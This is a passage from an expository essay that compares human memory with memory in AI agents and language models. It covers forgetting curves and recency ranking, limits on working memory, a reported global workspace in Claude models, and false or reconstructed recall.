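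Context also affects how likely a word is to appear. In the headlines that Schooler and Anderson analysed, "AIDS" appeared 1.8 percent of the time overall but 75 percent of the time when "virus" was present. Their theory multiplies the effects of context and past use, which assumes that the two are independent. That was approximately true of the headlines and of speech to children, but not of human memory. In their fourth experiment, a tenfold increase in the delay reduced the odds of recalling a word by about 65 percent with a strongly associated cue and 78 percent with a weak one, whereas the theory predicted equal reductions. Estimates based on the headlines still accounted for 94 percent of the variation across conditions in the first three experiments.

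People wrote the headlines and the emails, so human memory could have produced some of the pattern that is supposed to explain it. Journalists, for example, may return to a subject because they remember it. Jeffrey Stevens and colleagues published a more independent test in 2016. They found that how often and how recently wild chimpanzees had met helped to predict whether they would meet again. This supports the idea that animals face similar patterns of need, but it doesn't show that they forget at the matching rate.

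The theory concerns which memories to retrieve, and says little about which to erase. Schooler and Anderson argue that a mind should retrieve a memory only if

odds of needing it > cost of retrieving it / benefit if it is needed

If retrieving a memory takes one unit of effort and a useful memory is worth 20, retrieval is worthwhile when the chance of needing the memory is above about 5 percent. If retrieval takes a tenth of the effort, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. Making storage easier does not change the threshold. It lets an agent keep a message it will probably never use, but the agent still has to rank that message below more useful ones. Irrelevant material can also do harm after retrieval. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna answered more questions correctly when given only the relevant passages than when given the whole history.

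Designers of AI agents have adopted ranking by recency, but their scores don't always follow the human forgetting curve. Generative Agents, a simulation of a small town, scores each record for recency, importance and relevance. The recency score falls by 0.5 percent for each simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the record. Between the first day and the hundredth without retrieval, it shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its value, whereas the power law in the ACT-R example would leave a tenth. Because the program adds the three scores, a sufficiently relevant old record can still outrank newer ones.

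Neither curve is right for every agent. An agent that handles product returns may often need the record of an order during the order's first month and almost never afterwards, while the customer's preference for text messages stays useful for years. In general, retrieval should match the pattern of need, and a power law with a particular exponent suits only some environments. An agent may also have reasons to erase things that the theory doesn't cover, such as a customer's legal right to have personal data deleted.

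### Limited working memory

The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind. More recent estimates are lower, and Carruthers (2014), in *Evolution of Working Memory*, gives a limit of three or four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one, such as the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 remembered as a date. The estimates fell largely because later experiments prevented people from silently repeating the items or combining them into larger chunks.

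Working memory in other animals may have a similar limit. Carruthers describes a macaque that recalled the first three positions in a sequence but did no better than chance on the fourth. Horses that watched people put apples into two buckets could tell two apples from three, but not four from six. He cautions that few studies have tested people and animals in the same way. Some apparent tests of working memory also last minutes or hours, or allow the animal to continue after a distraction, which suggests it is using long-term memory.

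These results make it unlikely that people are more intelligent than monkeys because they have a larger store, although differences in working memory between people do predict differences in reasoning. The results also don't show whether the limit comes from the task or the brain. Primates share much of the relevant anatomy, so they could have inherited a common limit. A general argument for a small working memory is that the computation needed to compare items grows quickly with their number, since four items form 6 pairs and 100 items form 4,950. This argument doesn't explain why the limit should be four.

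Early tests suggested that language models have a limited working memory, as people do, even though their context can hold a whole novel. In the *n*-back task, a participant sees a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's performance fell sharply from 1-back to 3-back, as people's does. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis tested a range of open models in 2024 and concluded that poor scores were at least partly due to models misunderstanding the task or failing to keep following its rules. A low score is therefore weak evidence of limited working memory. Both studies also used models that are now well out of date.

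People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, which is called the *serial-position effect*. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz found that 30 seconds of counting after the list removed the advantage for the last words but not for the first. The usual explanation is that the last words are still in working memory, while people have rehearsed the first words more.

Nelson Liu and colleagues found a similar curve in language models in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model was right about 76 percent of the time when that document came first, 54 percent when it was in the middle and 63 percent when it came last. The human explanation doesn't apply, because the model had every document in its context and rehearsed none of them. The curve probably arises partly because every later token in a transformer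 can draw on the earliest ones, while the final tokens are closest to the question. Later models have largely overcome the problem for simple searches. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find over 99 percent of single facts hidden in texts of up to a million tokens.

### A global workspace in language models

Storing many things is different from thinking about them all at once. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain's many specialised processes run in parallel and share information through a small common workspace, which items compete to enter. This would explain why people concentrating on one thing can miss something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit, and why they respond more slowly to the second of two signals in quick succession.

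Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something similar. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. By averaging over 1,000 texts, they identified representations of concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, even if it never does. They called the set of these representations the J-space.

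The researchers then tested whether the model reasons with these concepts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The concept "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of 50 two-step questions.

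Other abilities did not depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and gave the franc as the country's former currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space concepts at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

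The J-space also has a limited capacity. About 25 word representations are active at a time, but many describe the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. If the list changed from animals to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals. The model could keep a concept active while copying a sentence, but was less able to do so during multi-step arithmetic.

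Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome the result. Both neuroscientists helped develop the brain-based version of the theory, and they discussed the research with Anthropic while it was in progress. They stress that nobody designed the separation between the workspace and other processing or trained the model to have it. However, they identify several differences from people, including that the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing and that the model lacks the sustained activity that keeps a thought going in the brain.

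In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, a change known as ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by giving the model a mixture of two country names. Early layers represented both countries in proportion to the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the model mostly settled on one. This resembles ignition, although it is still unclear how closely the competition between the two countries matches competition in people.

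*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that attention has no separate circuit, like the brain's, for controlling what enters and leaves working memory. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can still control some of this. When it had to break lines at the right width, the number of characters in a line influenced its output without appearing in the J-space, but the number did appear there when the researchers asked for it. They have not identified the mechanism, so the model may have this control without a separate circuit for it.

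The most important difference from human working memory is that a language model can retrieve any earlier part of its context, whereas a person who stops attending to a phone number soon forgets it. The model therefore has a narrow focus but a very large store to draw on. Human working memory has to provide both the focus and much of the short-term storage.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this kind of organisation is a solution that learning systems converge on, and "not an accident of biological implementation". The experiments make that plausible, but they tested only one company's models, which learned from human writing. Engineers had also built into these models a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to, so broadcasting was easy to learn. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may misjudge the workspace's size and exaggerate how much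 of the model's reasoning is in words.

Any agent with one body must choose between conflicting actions, whatever its hardware. A driver, for example, cannot turn left and right at once. A language model likewise has to choose a single next token. The Common Model's rule of one action per cycle also applies to internal acts such as searching memory. But an artificial agent could run several searches in parallel and would need to choose only when their results required conflicting actions.

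### Reconstructive recall

People rebuild memories from fragments and general knowledge, and the result can be wrong. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents. Students asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other estimated about 41 miles per hour on average, compared with 34 for those asked about cars that "hit" each other. In a second experiment, 32 percent of the "smashed" group and 14 percent of the "hit" group remembered, a week later, seeing broken glass that was not in the film.

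In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott produced false memories with word lists. After hearing words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", people recalled the missing word "sleep" in 40 percent of cases in one experiment and 55 percent in another. In a possible parallel, after Claude had read a few animal names, its J-space contained many other animals that had not yet appeared in the list. But Claude could still check the list in its context, and the presence of a related concept in the J-space doesn't mean Claude would report having read it.

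Human memory also keeps more exact detail than these experiments suggest. *The accuracy of mothers memories of conversations with their preschool children* describes a 1977 study by Walter Kintsch and Elizabeth Bates in which students could tell sentences they had heard in a lecture from paraphrases two and five days later. They were best at recognising jokes and asides. But recognising a sentence is easier than reproducing it, and people rarely remember a long conversation word for word.

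Some distortion is useful when the original record is unreliable. Suppose cars on a road average 40 miles per hour, with a standard deviation of 5, and a witness's memory of one car's speed typically errs by 5. If the witness remembers 50, the best estimate is 45, halfway between the memory and the average. Combining the two reduces the typical error from 5 to about 3.5 miles per hour. Any mind with imperfect records would benefit from this correction, but a mind with an exact measurement would have no reason to make it, which suggests that this kind of reconstruction depends on the quality of the record.

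An agent that stores its conversations unchanged can retrieve the exact words of a message years later. It may still retrieve the wrong message or misread the right one, and the message itself may be false. If the agent keeps only a summary that turns "the base was cracked when I opened the box" into "customer broke lamp", it cannot discover the mistake.

Recall from a language model's weights resembles human reconstruction. The weights don't contain a separate record of each document, so the model produces an answer from everything it has learned about similar cases. It may recite a text that appeared many times in training, as people can recite a song, but invent details about an obscure person. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that we should expect such errors for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had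 only that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also blamed tests that encourage models to guess by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Shared weights can cause errors even while a network is learning correctly. *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* describes mathematical work by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli on "illusory correlations", false beliefs that a network temporarily acquires while learning general structure. For example, a network that has learned that most animals have bones may attribute bones to worms until it learns finer distinctions. Children make similar mistakes. Both brains and computers can make these errors, because they come from generalising before learning the exceptions.

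People and language models can also lose track of where information came from. A witness to an accident may remember a detail from a later question as something they saw, and a model answering from its weights usually cannot identify the document from which it learned a fact. An agent can avoid some of these errors by storing the source and date with each record and checking them before it answers.
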